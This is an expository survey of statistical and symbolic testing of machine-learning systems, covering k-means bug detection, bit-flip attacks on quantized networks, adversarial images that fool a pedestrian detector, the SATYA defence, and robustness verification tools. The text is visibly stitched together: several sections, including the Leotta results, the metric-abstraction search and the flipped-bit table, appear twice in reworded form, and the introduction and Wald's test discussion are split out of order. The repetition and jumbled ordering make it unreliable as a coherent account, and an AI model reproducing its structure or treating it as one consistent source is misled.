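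In *How Do Implementation Bugs Affect the Results of Machine Learning Algorithms?*, Leotta, Olianas and colleagues (2019) measured how often bugs go unnoticed in two other programs, a small neural network and a logistic regression classifier. They used a tool to make 1,308 copies of the code, each with one altered line, and ran every copy on nine datasets. Accuracy stayed exactly the same in 65% of the runs for the neural network and 77% for logistic regression. These figures overstate how well the algorithms tolerate errors, because the program never reached the altered line in 39% of the neural network runs and 51% of the logistic regression runs. When it did reach the line, accuracy stayed the same in 42% of runs for the neural network and 52% for logistic regression.

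Thirteen of the copies lost at least 20 percentage points of accuracy on one dataset and no more than 5 on any of the others. In one of them, a plus sign in place of a minus lowered accuracy by 38 points on a dataset of body measurements but by at most 1.3 points on the other eight. The library's own tests did not detect the error, and a tester who had chosen any one of those eight datasets would probably have missed it too.

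Hypothesis tests can separate such errors from ordinary variation, provided that some dataset reveals them. In *Statistically Rigorous Testing of Clustering Implementations*, Yin, Musco and colleagues ran k-means from the same starting points in six toolkits and compared the distributions of the scores on 162 datasets. Excluding the toolkit R, no two toolkits differed significantly on more than nine datasets, and chance alone would produce about eight such differences at the 5% level. R differed from each of the others on 39 to 48 datasets. Musco and colleagues point out that R stops iterating early by default.

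Yin and colleagues also tested k-means++, a variant that chooses its starting points more carefully. On a set of DNA sequences, the toolkit WEKA never scored above 0.41, while the other toolkits all scored a perfect 1 in every run. WEKA's developers traced the problem to a default setting that rescales the data. In both cases the likely cause was a default setting rather than a coding error, and the tests could reveal it only because the benchmark happened to contain suitable data.

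### Searching for an input that reveals the error

Ramanathan and colleagues wanted to construct data that would reveal an error instead. They start with a correct program and a version with a suspected error, and look for an input on which the two programs' average outputs differ. Programs that behave randomly rarely have an input on which they always disagree, so a solver searching for one would usually fail.

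K-means compares distances between points, and solvers are slow at the squaring and adding needed to compute them. The search therefore chooses the distances first and works out the coordinates afterwards. Ramanathan and colleagues call the list of distances and group labels a metric abstraction. Shifting or rotating a set of points does not change the distances between them, so the search also avoids trying the same arrangement twice.

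Their proof that suitable points always exist is mistaken. It assumes that any distances satisfying the triangle inequality will fit some set of points almost exactly. But if one point is at distance 1 from each of three others, and those three are at distance 2 from one another, the first point would have to lie halfway between every pair of the others, which is impossible. The mistake can waste search time but cannot produce a false test case, because the next step runs k-means on actual points.

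The program runs both versions n times on these points, giving them the same random numbers each time, and computes

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √((σ₁² + σ₂²)/n),

where x̄₁ and x̄₂ are the average outputs and σ₁ and σ₂ their standard deviations. Suppose the output is 1 when the first two points end up in the same group and 0 otherwise. If this happens in 24 of 30 runs of the correct version and 9 of 30 runs of the other, t is about 4.5, a value that chance would very rarely produce if the true averages were equal. The search reports the points once the test reaches a chosen level of confidence, such as 99%.

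That 99% is too optimistic. The program recalculates t after every run and stops as soon as t is large enough, so t has many opportunities to cross the threshold by chance. The program also keeps trying new sets of points until one succeeds. Even if the risk of a false alarm were only 1% per set, a search through 100 sets would produce at least one false alarm 63% of the time. A tester can guard against this by repeating the comparison on the reported points with fresh runs.

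### What the flipped bits showed

In the k-means experiment, Ramanathan and colleagues introduced each error by flipping one of the four lowest bits in the x or y coordinate of one point, which changed that coordinate by 1, 2, 4 or 8. In each of the eight cases, 100 random tests failed to find points for which the flip changed the grouping. The guided search found such points in every case with at most 100 samples, and the flip changed the grouping with at least 70% probability.

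One of their test cases asks k-means to divide four points into two groups: A = (134, 0), B = (64, 0), C = (100, 30) and D = (0, 0). The flip moves A to (135, 0). The total squared distances for the two competing groupings are easy to calculate:

| Position of A | A, B, C together and D alone | A with C and B with D |
|---|---|---|
| (134, 0) | 3,050.7 | 3,076.0 |
| (135, 0) | 3,120.7 | 3,110.5 |

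The first grouping is better at 134 and the second at 135. The same calculation confirms that the flip changes which grouping is better in the other seven cases, although the published "correct" and "incorrect" groupings seem to be swapped in the case where the first point is (549, 1792).

Whether a program reveals the flip depends on its version of k-means. The basic procedure can start from any of the six pairs of the four points. Four of these pairs lead to the second grouping and two to the first, whether A is at 134 or 135, so this test case would not expose the flip. Ramanathan and colleagues cite a version by Hartigan and Wong that also checks whether moving a single point to the other group would lower the total, and this version does switch groupings.

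The paper's abstract describes the flips as bugs in implementations of k-means, but the flipped bits were in the data. A correct program that receives 135 instead of 134 should return the new grouping. The test cases can therefore expose a fault that corrupts data before it reaches the algorithm, such as a bad memory cell, but they do not identify a wrong line of code. The comparison with random testing is also weaker than it looks. A hundred failed attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 3%, and k-means on four points is so fast that a tester could make thousands of attempts.

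### Proving that no flipped bit matters

Later work applied symbolic methods to bit flips inside a neural network. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who corrupt a network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of a memory chip. In a network with 8-bit weights, the format that Tesla's self-driving chip uses, one flipped bit can turn 85 into −43. The paper's tool, BFAVerifier, tries to prove that no such flip changes the network's answer for any input in a given set.

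The tool treats the attacked weight as an unknown. In one example, a four-bit weight of −1 can become 7, −5, −3 or −2 after a single flip. The tool calculates the range of outputs the network could produce if the weight took any value in an interval covering the possible flips. If the answer stays the same across the whole range, the proof is complete. If not, the result is inconclusive, because the interval also contains values that no flip can produce. The tool can then divide the interval into smaller ones or pass an exact version of the problem to a solver.

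Zhang and colleagues tested networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden units that recognise handwritten digits or advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The interval method was up to 30 times as fast as analysing each corrupted network separately, and the complete tool proved most of the benchmark networks safe from the bit flips studied. These proofs need no hypothesis test because a network with fixed weights always produces the same output for the same input, whereas the result of k-means depends on its random start. The proofs cover only the attacks the analyst specifies, which by default corrupt one weight at a time.

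### Invisible changes that defeat a human detector

The OpenCV human detector divides an image into small regions and counts the directions in which brightness changes in each one. These counts are called a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG). A non-neural classifier trained on example images then uses them to decide whether a person is present.

The method adjusts for differences in lighting, and the detector still found the person in frames that Ramanathan and colleagues had made extremely bright or extremely dark. But it found nobody in some other frames they produced, which looked identical to the originals to the naked eye. Large changes to an image are therefore not necessarily the hardest test.

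These frames are counterexamples to the requirement that a harmless change should leave the answer the same. Ramanathan and colleagues present a few examples without a failure rate or the number of frames they tried, so their results do not show how common such failures are. They also do not explain what replaces the metric abstraction when the input is an image rather than a set of points. It is not surprising that the detector sometimes fails, since they report that it had a miss rate of 0.1 on a standard collection of photographs.

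### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

To find out how often small changes defeat a detector, a tester can alter an image at random many times and count the failures. Abraham Wald's test, which Younes and Simmons used for statistical model checking, lets the tester check the count after every run without increasing the risk of error.

Let p be the probability that the detector still finds the person in a randomly altered copy. The tester compares two hypotheses, H₀: p = p₀ and H₁: p = p₁, where p₁ is the larger. After n independent copies, s of which pass, the likelihood ratio is

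L = [p₁^s (1 − p₁)^(n−s)] / [p₀^s (1 − p₀)^(n−s)].

As in Younes and Simmons's procedure, the tester stops and accepts H₁ if the ratio reaches an upper threshold, A, or stops and accepts H₀ if it reaches a lower threshold, B.

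## Decision procedures with hypothesis tests: clustering code and a human detector

Testers who cannot specify the correct output can still check whether two runs that should agree do so. *Integrating Symbolic and Statistical Methods for Testing Intelligent Systems*, a 2016 DATE conference paper by Ramanathan, Pullum, Jha and colleagues, describes a search based on this idea. A symbolic procedure proposes inputs, and a hypothesis test determines whether a small error changes the output by more than chance would. The researchers tried the method on k-means, a common program for grouping data, and on a human detector from OpenCV, a free computer-vision library.

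### Why bugs stay hidden in k-means

K-means divides points into k groups. It starts from k positions called centroids, then assigns every point to the nearest centroid and moves each centroid to the average of its group, repeating these two steps until the groups stop changing. The goal is to minimize the total squared distance between the points and their centroids. The program can stop at a grouping that is not the best one, because it only makes small improvements to the current one.

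Users often pick the starting positions at random, so a correct program can give different answers on different runs. In *SmokeOut*, Musco, Yin and Neamtiu ran k-means 30 times from random starts in each of six software toolkits. On a well-known set of flower measurements, five of the six produced scores between 0.41 and 0.73, where 1 means perfect agreement with the true species and 0 means no better than random grouping. A bug that lowered the score from 0.7 to 0.5 would be hard to tell from an unlucky start.

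Leotta, Olianas and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Implementation Bugs Affect the Results of Machine Learning Algorithms?*, measured how often bugs go unnoticed in two other programs, a small neural network and a logistic regression classifier. They used a tool to make 1,308 copies of the code, each with one altered line, and ran each copy on nine datasets. Accuracy stayed exactly the same in 65% of the runs for the neural network and 77% for logistic regression. These figures overstate how well the algorithms tolerate bugs, because the program never reached the altered line in 39% and 51% of the runs, respectively. In the runs that reached it, accuracy stayed the same 42% and 52% of the time.

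Thirteen of the copies lost at least 20 percentage points of accuracy on one dataset and no more than 5 on any other. In one of these copies, a plus sign in place of a minus lowered accuracy by 38 points on a set of body measurements but by at most 1.3 points on the other eight datasets. The library's own tests did not detect the error, and a tester who had chosen any of those eight datasets would probably have missed it too.

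Hypothesis tests can separate such errors from ordinary variation if some dataset reveals them. In *Statistically Rigorous Testing of Clustering Implementations*, Yin, Musco and colleagues ran k-means from the same starting points in six toolkits and compared the score distributions on 162 datasets. Excluding R, no two toolkits differed significantly on more than nine datasets, and chance alone would produce about eight such differences at the 5% level. R differed from each of the others on 39 to 48 datasets. The researchers note that R stops iterating early by default.

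Yin and colleagues also tested k-means++, a variant that chooses its starting points more carefully. On a set of DNA sequences, the toolkit WEKA never scored above 0.41, while the other toolkits all scored a perfect 1 in every run. WEKA's developers traced the problem to a default setting that rescales the data. In both cases the likely cause was a default setting rather than a coding error, and the tests revealed it only because the benchmark happened to contain suitable data.

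### Searching for an input that reveals the error

Ramanathan and colleagues instead wanted to construct data that would reveal an error. They started with a correct program and a version with a suspected error, then looked for an input on which the two programs' average outputs differ. A solver could look for an input on which the two always disagree, but programs that behave randomly rarely have one.

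K-means compares distances, and solvers are slow at the squaring and adding needed to compute them, so the search chooses the distances between points directly and works out the coordinates afterwards. Ramanathan and colleagues call the list of distances and group labels a metric abstraction. Shifting or rotating a set of points does not change its distances, so the search also avoids trying shifted or rotated copies of the same arrangement.

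The proof that suitable points always exist is mistaken. It assumes that some set of points will match any distances almost exactly, provided the distances satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose one point is at distance 1 from each of three others, and those three are at distance 2 from one another. These distances satisfy the inequality, but the first point would have to lie halfway between every pair of the others, which is impossible. The mistake can waste search time but cannot produce a false test case, because the next step runs k-means on actual points.

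The program runs both versions n times on these points, giving them the same random numbers each time, and computes

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √((σ₁² + σ₂²)/n),

where x̄₁ and x̄₂ are the average outputs and σ₁ and σ₂ their standard deviations. Suppose the output is 1 when the first two points end up in the same group and 0 otherwise. If this happens in 24 of 30 runs of the correct version and 9 of 30 runs of the other, t is about 4.5, a value that chance would very rarely produce if the true averages were equal. The search reports the points once the test reaches a chosen level of confidence, such as 99%.

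That 99% is too optimistic. The program recalculates t after every run and stops as soon as t is large enough, so it has many chances to stop on a random fluctuation. It also keeps trying new sets of points until one succeeds. Even with a false-alarm risk of 1% per set, a search through 100 sets would raise at least one false alarm 63% of the time. A tester can guard against this by repeating the comparison on the reported points with fresh runs.

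### What the flipped bits showed

In the k-means experiment, Ramanathan and colleagues introduced errors by flipping one of the four lowest bits in either the x or the y coordinate of one point, which gave eight cases. Flipping the lowest bit changes a coordinate by 1, from 134 to 135 for example, and flipping the fourth-lowest changes it by 8. In each case, 100 random tests failed to find points for which the flip changed the grouping. The guided search found such points in all eight cases, using at most 100 samples, and the flip changed the grouping with at least 70% probability.

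One of their test cases asks k-means to divide four points into two groups: A = (134, 0), B = (64, 0), C = (100, 30) and D = (0, 0). The flip moves A to (135, 0). The total squared distances for the two competing groupings are easy to calculate:

| Position of A | A, B, C together and D alone | A with C and B with D |
|---|---|---|
| (134, 0) | 3,050.7 | 3,076.0 |
| (135, 0) | 3,120.7 | 3,110.5 |

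The first grouping is better at 134 and the second at 135. The same calculation confirms that the flip changes which grouping is better in the other seven cases, although in one of them, where the first point is (549, 1792), the published "correct" and "incorrect" groupings seem to be swapped.

Whether the flip shows up depends on the program's version of k-means. The basic procedure can start from any of six pairs of the four points. Four pairs lead to the second grouping and two to the first, whether A is at 134 or 135, so this test case would not expose the flip. Ramanathan and colleagues cite a version by Hartigan and Wong that also checks whether moving a single point to the other group would lower the total, and this version does switch groupings.

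The flipped bits were in the data, although the paper's abstract describes the flips as bugs in implementations of k-means. A correct program that receives 135 instead of 134 should return the new grouping. The test cases can therefore expose a fault that corrupts data before it reaches the algorithm, such as a bad memory cell, but they do not identify a wrong line of code. The comparison with random testing is also weaker than it looks. A hundred failed attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 3%, and k-means on four points runs fast enough for a tester to make thousands of attempts easily.

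The thresholds follow from a short argument. Let α be the probability of accepting H₁ when H₀ is true (a Type I error), and β the probability of accepting H₀ when H₁ is true. Consider all the sequences of passes and failures that end with L at or above A. By the definition of L, each of them is at least A times as probable under H₁ as under H₀. Adding up their probabilities gives 1 − β under H₁ and α under H₀, so

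1 − β ≥ Aα, and therefore A ≤ (1 − β)/α.

The same argument for the sequences that end at or below B gives B ≥ β/(1 − α). Wald's test uses these two limits as its thresholds. L usually overshoots a threshold slightly, so the actual error probabilities differ a little from the chosen ones, but they cannot exceed α/(1 − β) and β/(1 − α). If the tester chooses 5% for both, neither can exceed 5.3%.

This argument does not depend on the number of runs, so the tester may stop whenever L crosses a threshold. The t-test in the k-means search does not allow this. However, Wald's formula for L requires the runs to be independent and p to be constant.

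### MAYA: alterations built from a neural network's filters

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing using CNN Features for Synthesis of Adversarial Counterexamples* (Raj, Jha and colleagues, 2017), an Oak Ridge National Laboratory report, combines Wald's test with a faster way of finding counterexamples. The researchers' tool, MAYA, repeatedly alters an image and runs the detector on the result. It stops when the detector fails or when the test rejects the hypothesis that the detector is correct at most 99% of the time in favor of the alternative that it is correct at least 99.9999% of the time. The researchers set the Type I error to 0.00001.

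The alterations come from a neural network trained to recognise objects in photographs. The first layer of this network has 96 filters, each a small pattern of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours. MAYA scales such patterns down to faint values and uses them to alter the image. Raj and colleagues compared this with changing individual pixels at random, using five images in which the OpenCV detector had found a person:

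| Image | Random changes tried | Time (seconds) | Filter-based changes tried | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39,806 | 7,843 | 1,055 | 210 |
| 2 | over 50,000 | over 9,864 | 914 | 181 |
| 3 | 34,249 | 6,726 | 1,385 | 274 |
| 4 | 18,180 | 3,532 | 479 | 96 |
| 5 | 36,295 | 7,140 | 856 | 171 |

MAYA was 25 to 55 times as fast, entirely because it needed fewer attempts. Each attempt took about 0.2 seconds with either method. On photographs from a standard pedestrian database, MAYA took between one second and eight and a half minutes. It also found altered pictures of a dog, a cat and a rocking chair that an object-recognition network misclassified, in searches that took between 6 and 72 minutes.

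### When 1,146 passes are misleading

With Raj and colleagues' settings, the test would stop after 1,146 passes in a row without a counterexample, a number they do not report. After n passes and no failures, L = (0.999999/0.99)^n, and the test rejects the 99% hypothesis when L reaches about 1/0.00001, or 100,000.

Random pixel changes took at least 18,180 attempts to make the detector fail on each image. A test using these changes and the stopping rule would have ended after 1,146 passes each time, and the detector would have passed despite having counterexamples. The conclusion that it was correct on more than 99% of randomly altered copies could still have been true, because one failure in 18,180 is far below 1%. But filter-based changes made the same detector fail on the same images after 479 to 1,385 attempts, so a good result for one kind of alteration gives little reassurance about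 another.

For the third image, MAYA found its counterexample after 1,385 attempts, 239 more than the stopping rule should have allowed. Either the table's figure is not a count of the test's samples, or the rule was not active during that search.

Wald's test also requires independent draws, and Raj and colleagues do not say that MAYA's alterations are independent. For the object-recognition network, MAYA used the gap between the two highest confidence values as a measure of progress. If the search uses this gap to choose the next alteration, the search is a form of falsification, and 1,146 passes would not support a bound on any failure rate.

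Even with independent draws, rejecting "at most 99% correct" does not establish "at least 99.9999% correct". A detector that was correct on 99.9% of altered copies would have a 32% chance of passing 1,146 times in a row. A tester would need about 11.5 million consecutive passes to support the 99.9999% figure directly at the same risk of error. Under Wald's test, either verdict is acceptable when the truth lies between the two hypotheses. That is reasonable when the hypotheses are close together, but here the failure rates they allow differ by a factor of 10,000.

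Raj and colleagues report two limits on the counterexamples. MAYA stops at the first failure, so the altered image lies very close to the boundary between images the detector gets right and those it gets wrong. A system that combines the detector's answers for several slightly different copies of the image could therefore still recognise the person. An altered image also stopped causing a failure after the researchers printed and scanned it at 600 dots per inch, even though they had already saved and reloaded every image as an ordinary file to exclude pixel values that no camera could record.

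A car's detector receives its images from a camera, so these counterexamples are weak evidence that it would miss a real pedestrian. A follow-up, *Testing Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems Using Fuzzing Features From Convolutional Neural Networks* (Raj, Jha and colleagues, 2017), also reported counterexamples for a self-driving car, but the car was in a simulator.

### SATYA: the same test as a defence

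If a deliberately altered image lies close to a classifier's decision boundary, its neighbours may still receive the correct label. *SATYA* (Raj, Pullum and colleagues, 2017) uses this idea to correct a classifier's answers. The method takes the classifier's first and second choices for an image and changes the image step by step until the second choice becomes the first. It then finds a point on the boundary between the two labels and samples random images at a fixed distance around that point. The classifier labels each sample, and Wald's test determines when one label has enough votes to be chosen.

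In the experiments, the two hypotheses were that the second choice receives less than 47% or more than 53% of the votes, with an error probability of one in a million. With these settings, each vote moves the logarithm of L up or down by the same amount, so sampling stops when one label leads by 115 votes. A unanimous neighbourhood needs 115 samples, and a 60–40 split needs about 575. If neither label has won after 2,000 samples, SATYA chooses the one with more votes, but the error guarantee no longer applies.

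Raj and colleagues tested SATYA on 50,000 images that a program called DeepFool had altered to fool each of two classifiers. SATYA recovered the correct label for 95.76% of the images for CaffeNet and 97.43% for GoogLeNet. Sampling around the altered image without looking for the boundary did almost as well. On a set of 10,000 images, this simpler method reached 93.40% and 96.55%, compared with 95.52% and 97.69% for SATYA.

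The one-in-a-million bound applies only to the outcome of the vote, so the winning label can still be wrong. SATYA mislabelled about 4% of the altered CaffeNet images. Sampling error can explain hardly any of these mistakes, so in most of them the wrong label must have been more common in the neighbourhood, or the labels there must have been too evenly split for the guarantee to apply.

The defence also spoils some correct answers. On unaltered images, SATYA spoiled 1,808 of CaffeNet's 36,882 correct answers (4.9%) and corrected 919 wrong ones, so accuracy fell only from 73.76% to 71.99%. It spoiled 1.4% of GoogLeNet's correct answers.

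DeepFool is an easy attack for this method to handle because it changes an image gradually and stops at the first wrong label, which leaves the correct label as the classifier's second choice. A rule that always picked the second choice would therefore get nearly all of these altered images right and nearly all ordinary ones wrong. SATYA only has to decide whether an image is altered or ordinary. It would fail against an attack that pushed the correct label into third place, although Raj and colleagues suggest comparing more than two labels.

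SATYA is also too slow for a camera that delivers thirty images a second. With CaffeNet on a single graphics card, it handled about 91% of the altered images and 70% of the originals within four seconds, and the slowest altered image took 22 seconds. The researchers propose running the votes in parallel.

Raj's doctoral dissertation, *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2020), used sampling to measure confidence instead of repairing labels. The method changes the features that most influenced the classifier's answer and counts how often the answer stays the same. For a classifier trained on handwritten digits, 70% of digit images scored above 0.85, compared with 19% of clothing images, which the classifier could not label correctly. Raj also found low scores for images altered by DeepFool and four other attacks. A low score can warn a user that an answer is unreliable, but the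 method does not guarantee that nearby images receive the same label, a guarantee that later robustness certificates aimed to provide.

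## Checking the images around one image: proof, sampling and mixtures of the two

A network that recognises a pedestrian in one image may miss the same pedestrian in a nearly identical copy, as an older detector did with MAYA's altered images. Local robustness means that the network's answer stays correct under every permitted change to one image. The tester picks an image that the network handles correctly and defines a set B of altered versions, for instance all images in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε. For an image x in B, the margin m(x) is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. The network is right about x when m(x) is above zero.

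Testers ask two different questions about B:

- "Any": does B contain any image with m(x) ≤ 0?
- "Share": do more than a small share θ of the images in B have m(x) ≤ 0?

The share depends on a test distribution over B, usually a uniform one. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, call this share the adversarial density and point out that the two questions can rank networks differently. One network's nearest failure may be further from the original image than another's, even though the first network fails on most of B and the second fails on only a small part of it.

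An attacker who can choose the image needs only one failure, so for security it matters most whether any nearby image fails. When changes to the image arise by chance, the share of nearby images that fail is often more useful. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) argues that a network for recognising objects in a car's path is unlikely to be perfectly robust, so the manufacturer needs to know how robust it is.

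### Propagating bounds through a small network

Symbolic verifiers answer the "any" question by calculating how low the margin can go. Take an image of two pixels with brightness x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.5, and a network with two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

m = h₁ − h₂.

The network reports a pedestrian, the correct answer, if m is above zero. On the original image, m is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Suppose each pixel may change by up to 0.2, so x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.8 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.7.

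The crudest method passes these ranges through the network. This puts h₁ between 0.2 and 1 and h₂ between 0 and 0.5, so m is at least 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. This bound is negative, so it proves nothing. It is also too low, because h₁ is lowest when x₁ is dark and h₂ is highest when x₁ is bright, and x₁ cannot be both at once.

A better method keeps the formulas in x₁ and x₂. The first unit never reaches zero, so h₁ is simply x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. For the second, x₁ − x₂ runs from −0.3 to 0.5, and over that range the bent curve of max(0, ·) never rises above the straight line joining its ends. This gives h₂ ≤ 0.625(x₁ − x₂ + 0.3), and therefore

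m ≥ 0.375x₁ + 1.625x₂ − 0.6875.

The right-hand side is lowest at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.3, where it is −0.05. This is much closer, but still inconclusive.

The verifier splits the problem at the bend. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then m = 2x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.1. If x₁ < x₂, then m = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.2. The margin is positive in both cases, so no permitted change alters the answer. But if each pixel may change by up to 0.3, the verifier finds a counterexample at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2, where m = −0.1.

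Each split can double the number of cases, so verifiers discard a case as soon as its straight-line bound is positive. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools combine such bounds with splitting and run the calculations on graphics cards.

### How far the proofs reached in 2026

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) noted in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* that the solver Reluplex could then handle networks with five inputs and about 300 units. The networks generate collision-avoidance advice for aircraft, and some of the checks took days or never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 questions about the same networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

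The table gives the results of the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, on those networks and seven sets of image problems.

| Problem set | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, tiny photographs in 100 classes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet, slightly larger photographs in 200 classes | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16, a photograph classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 0 |
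| A simplified YOLO object detector | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Small vision transformers | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Networks trained to be easy to verify, hard cases | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer problems leave out questions that a basic method could settle, so these figures understate the tool's ability on ordinary questions. The VGG-16 result looks better than it is, since some of its questions allow only one pixel to change. The YOLO model takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, far smaller than those from a car's camera. No tool proved any traffic-sign property; these properties allowed changes of 1 to 15 of the 256 brightness levels.

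For larger changes, the main obstacle is often the network rather than the verifier. Ladner and colleagues list classifiers trained specifically to resist small changes. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to two brightness levels, one of them labels 83.5% of the original images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved local robustness for 66%. Another 6.6% exceeded the 1,000-second limit. At eight levels, accuracy falls to 57.2% and the proved share to 35.5%. Only 1.3% ran out of time, so faster verifiers could add little there.

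Verifiers also have bugs. The organisers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the tool NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than the runner-up. However, the proposers had filtered out most questions that have counterexamples, so this set would rarely expose a false proof. Rounding is another weakness, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, whereas a real network rounds at every step, which may change the sign of a margin very close to zero.

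### Reaching tiny probabilities

Plain sampling can estimate the share of nearby images on which a network fails, whatever the network's size, but it is slow when failures are rare. If the failure probability is one in a billion, it takes about three billion draws to have a 95% chance of finding even one failure.

Webb and colleagues reach such probabilities by multi-level splitting, a method that physicists developed for simulating particles. It turns one rare event into a chain of common ones:

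1. Draw 10,000 images from B and calculate their margins.
2. Keep the tenth with the lowest margins. The highest margin among them becomes the current level.
3. Copy these survivors until there are 10,000 images again, then move each copy by 1,000 small random steps, refusing any step that leaves B or raises the margin above the level.
4. Repeat from the second step until the level reaches zero, then count the images that fail.

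Each round multiplies the estimate by 0.1. If eight rounds pass and 30% of the final images fail, the estimated share of failing images is 0.1⁸ × 0.3, or three in a billion. Each round uses about ten million runs of the network, so the whole search takes far fewer runs than plain sampling would.

The researchers tried this on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verifiers had already settled 500 properties of the network and found counterexamples to 172. Splitting found a counterexample for each of these 172, typically in about three seconds. Plain sampling missed eight of them, even with ten billion draws and about three minutes per property. On an image classifier with about two million parameters, which formal verifiers could not handle, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate.

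The method also revealed a side effect of robust training. As a digit classifier learned to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, its resistance to changes of 0.3 improved at first but began to decline after about 20 passes through the training data.

When no failure exists, the level never reaches zero, so the program stops and returns zero once its estimate falls below a chosen minimum. This result does not prove that no failure exists, even though the minimum in the digit experiment was about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. A digit image has 784 pixels, so a region that spans about 73% of the permitted range in every pixel fills only about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ of B, and an attacker could aim for such a region. The estimates also lack a guaranteed confidence interval, because they are accurate only if the random steps spread the copies widely enough. They agreed closely with plain sampling wherever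 failures were common enough for plain sampling to work.

### Listing every image a transformation can produce

Some sets of changes are small enough to check completely. An image can rotate by infinitely many angles, but pixel positions are whole numbers, so many angles give the same image. VeriVis, a tool by Pei and colleagues, finds the settings at which the image changes and runs the network once on each distinct image.

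For brightness, the tool only has to add each whole number in the permitted range. For rotation, each pixel follows a circle and jumps to a new position only when the circle crosses a line halfway between two rows or columns, so the tool collects the angles of all these crossings. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has at most 95,496 of them between −2 and 2 degrees. If the network's answer is right at every one, the tool has proved that no rotation in the range changes it, without looking inside the network. For the classifier VGG-19, checking rotation took about 12 minutes per image, and checking brightness took 5 seconds.

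Pei and colleagues tested 15 vision systems, including commercial services from Google and Amazon, and found violations in all of them. Across ten photographs, VGG-19 changed its label for an average of 25,308 rotated versions of each. For brightness changes, VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many violations as a guided search.

The paper reports that 31.7% of images had no violation, averaged over four transformations of 100,000 photographs. This figure is for a single network, MobileNet, which labels 70.7% of the originals correctly. The transformations did not include rotation. One was reflection, which includes turning the photograph upside down, and a label that changes as a result is not always a mistake.

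A tester can also use a complete list to answer the "share" question, weighting each image by the range of angles that produces it because the angles are unevenly spaced.

The list grows quickly when transformations combine. With 200 brightness settings for each of 95,496 rotations, checking VGG-19 would take about 31 hours per image. Arbitrary changes to every pixel are far too numerous to list. The proof also covers rotation only as the program computes it, with each pixel moved to the nearest whole position. A camera tilted by one degree blends neighbouring points of the scene and may record an image that is not on the list.

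### Testing the share against a threshold

Often the tester only needs to know whether the share is at most θ. Baluta and colleagues add a small tolerance η, so the test must distinguish shares up to θ from shares above θ + η, with an error probability of at most δ. One way is to estimate the share precisely and compare the estimate with θ. With θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, their formula for this method requires over 55 million samples, even when the true share is 0.3 and a much smaller sample would leave little doubt that it exceeds θ.

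Their tool, PROVERO, tries easier tests first. It checks whether the share is far below θ, which would mean "yes", and then whether it is far above θ + η, which would mean "no". If neither test succeeds, PROVERO moves the outer limits halfway towards the threshold and tries again. Only the last test has to separate θ from θ + η. Each test gets an equal part of δ, so the total risk of error stays within δ however many tests it runs. With a true share of 0.3, PROVERO needs 4,246 samples.

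Wald's sequential test would need even fewer samples in the same case, averaging about 2,100 with hypotheses of 0.1 and 0.101 and both error bounds at 1%. The saving therefore comes mainly from stopping early when the answer is clear, which testers could already do without PROVERO's sequence of intervals.

Baluta and colleagues ran PROVERO on 38 networks, the largest with about 50 million hidden units, and obtained certificates where existing verifiers gave no conclusive answer. They also searched for the largest distance ε at which PROVERO still certified a share below about 0.001. This distance correlated with the distance at which a standard attack first succeeded, with a coefficient of 0.96 for one digit classifier and 0.69 for another. Testers can therefore use it to compare networks without choosing an attack, but a counterexample may still lie much closer to the image than the certified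 distance.

### Learning a simple model and analysing it

PROVERO records only whether each sample passed. Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning*, also use the size of the margin. Their tool, DeepPAC, works in three stages:

1. It draws K images from B and records the margins.
2. It fits a linear formula to them, choosing the coefficients that make the largest gap λ between the formula and the recorded margins as small as possible.
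3. It calculates the lowest value that the formula minus λ takes anywhere in B. If this is positive, the network passes.

The third stage is symbolic and easy, because a linear formula has its minimum at a corner of B. The link between the formula and the network is statistical. With confidence 1 − δ, the gap exceeds λ on at most a share θ of B, provided that

K ≥ (2/θ)(ln(1/δ) + v),

where v is the number of values that the fit can adjust. The two-pixel network has three coefficients and λ, so v = 4. For θ = 0.01 and δ = 0.001 it needs 2,182 samples.

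DeepPAC thus answers the "any" question for the formula but only the "share" question for the network. A plain test of 688 samples with no failures would support the same statement about the share. The fitted formula makes DeepPAC harder to pass than the plain test, because a network whose margin slopes towards zero near the edge of B may fail even if it classified every sample correctly. Li and colleagues consider this an advantage because they think existing statistical methods often overstate the distance within which a network is robust.

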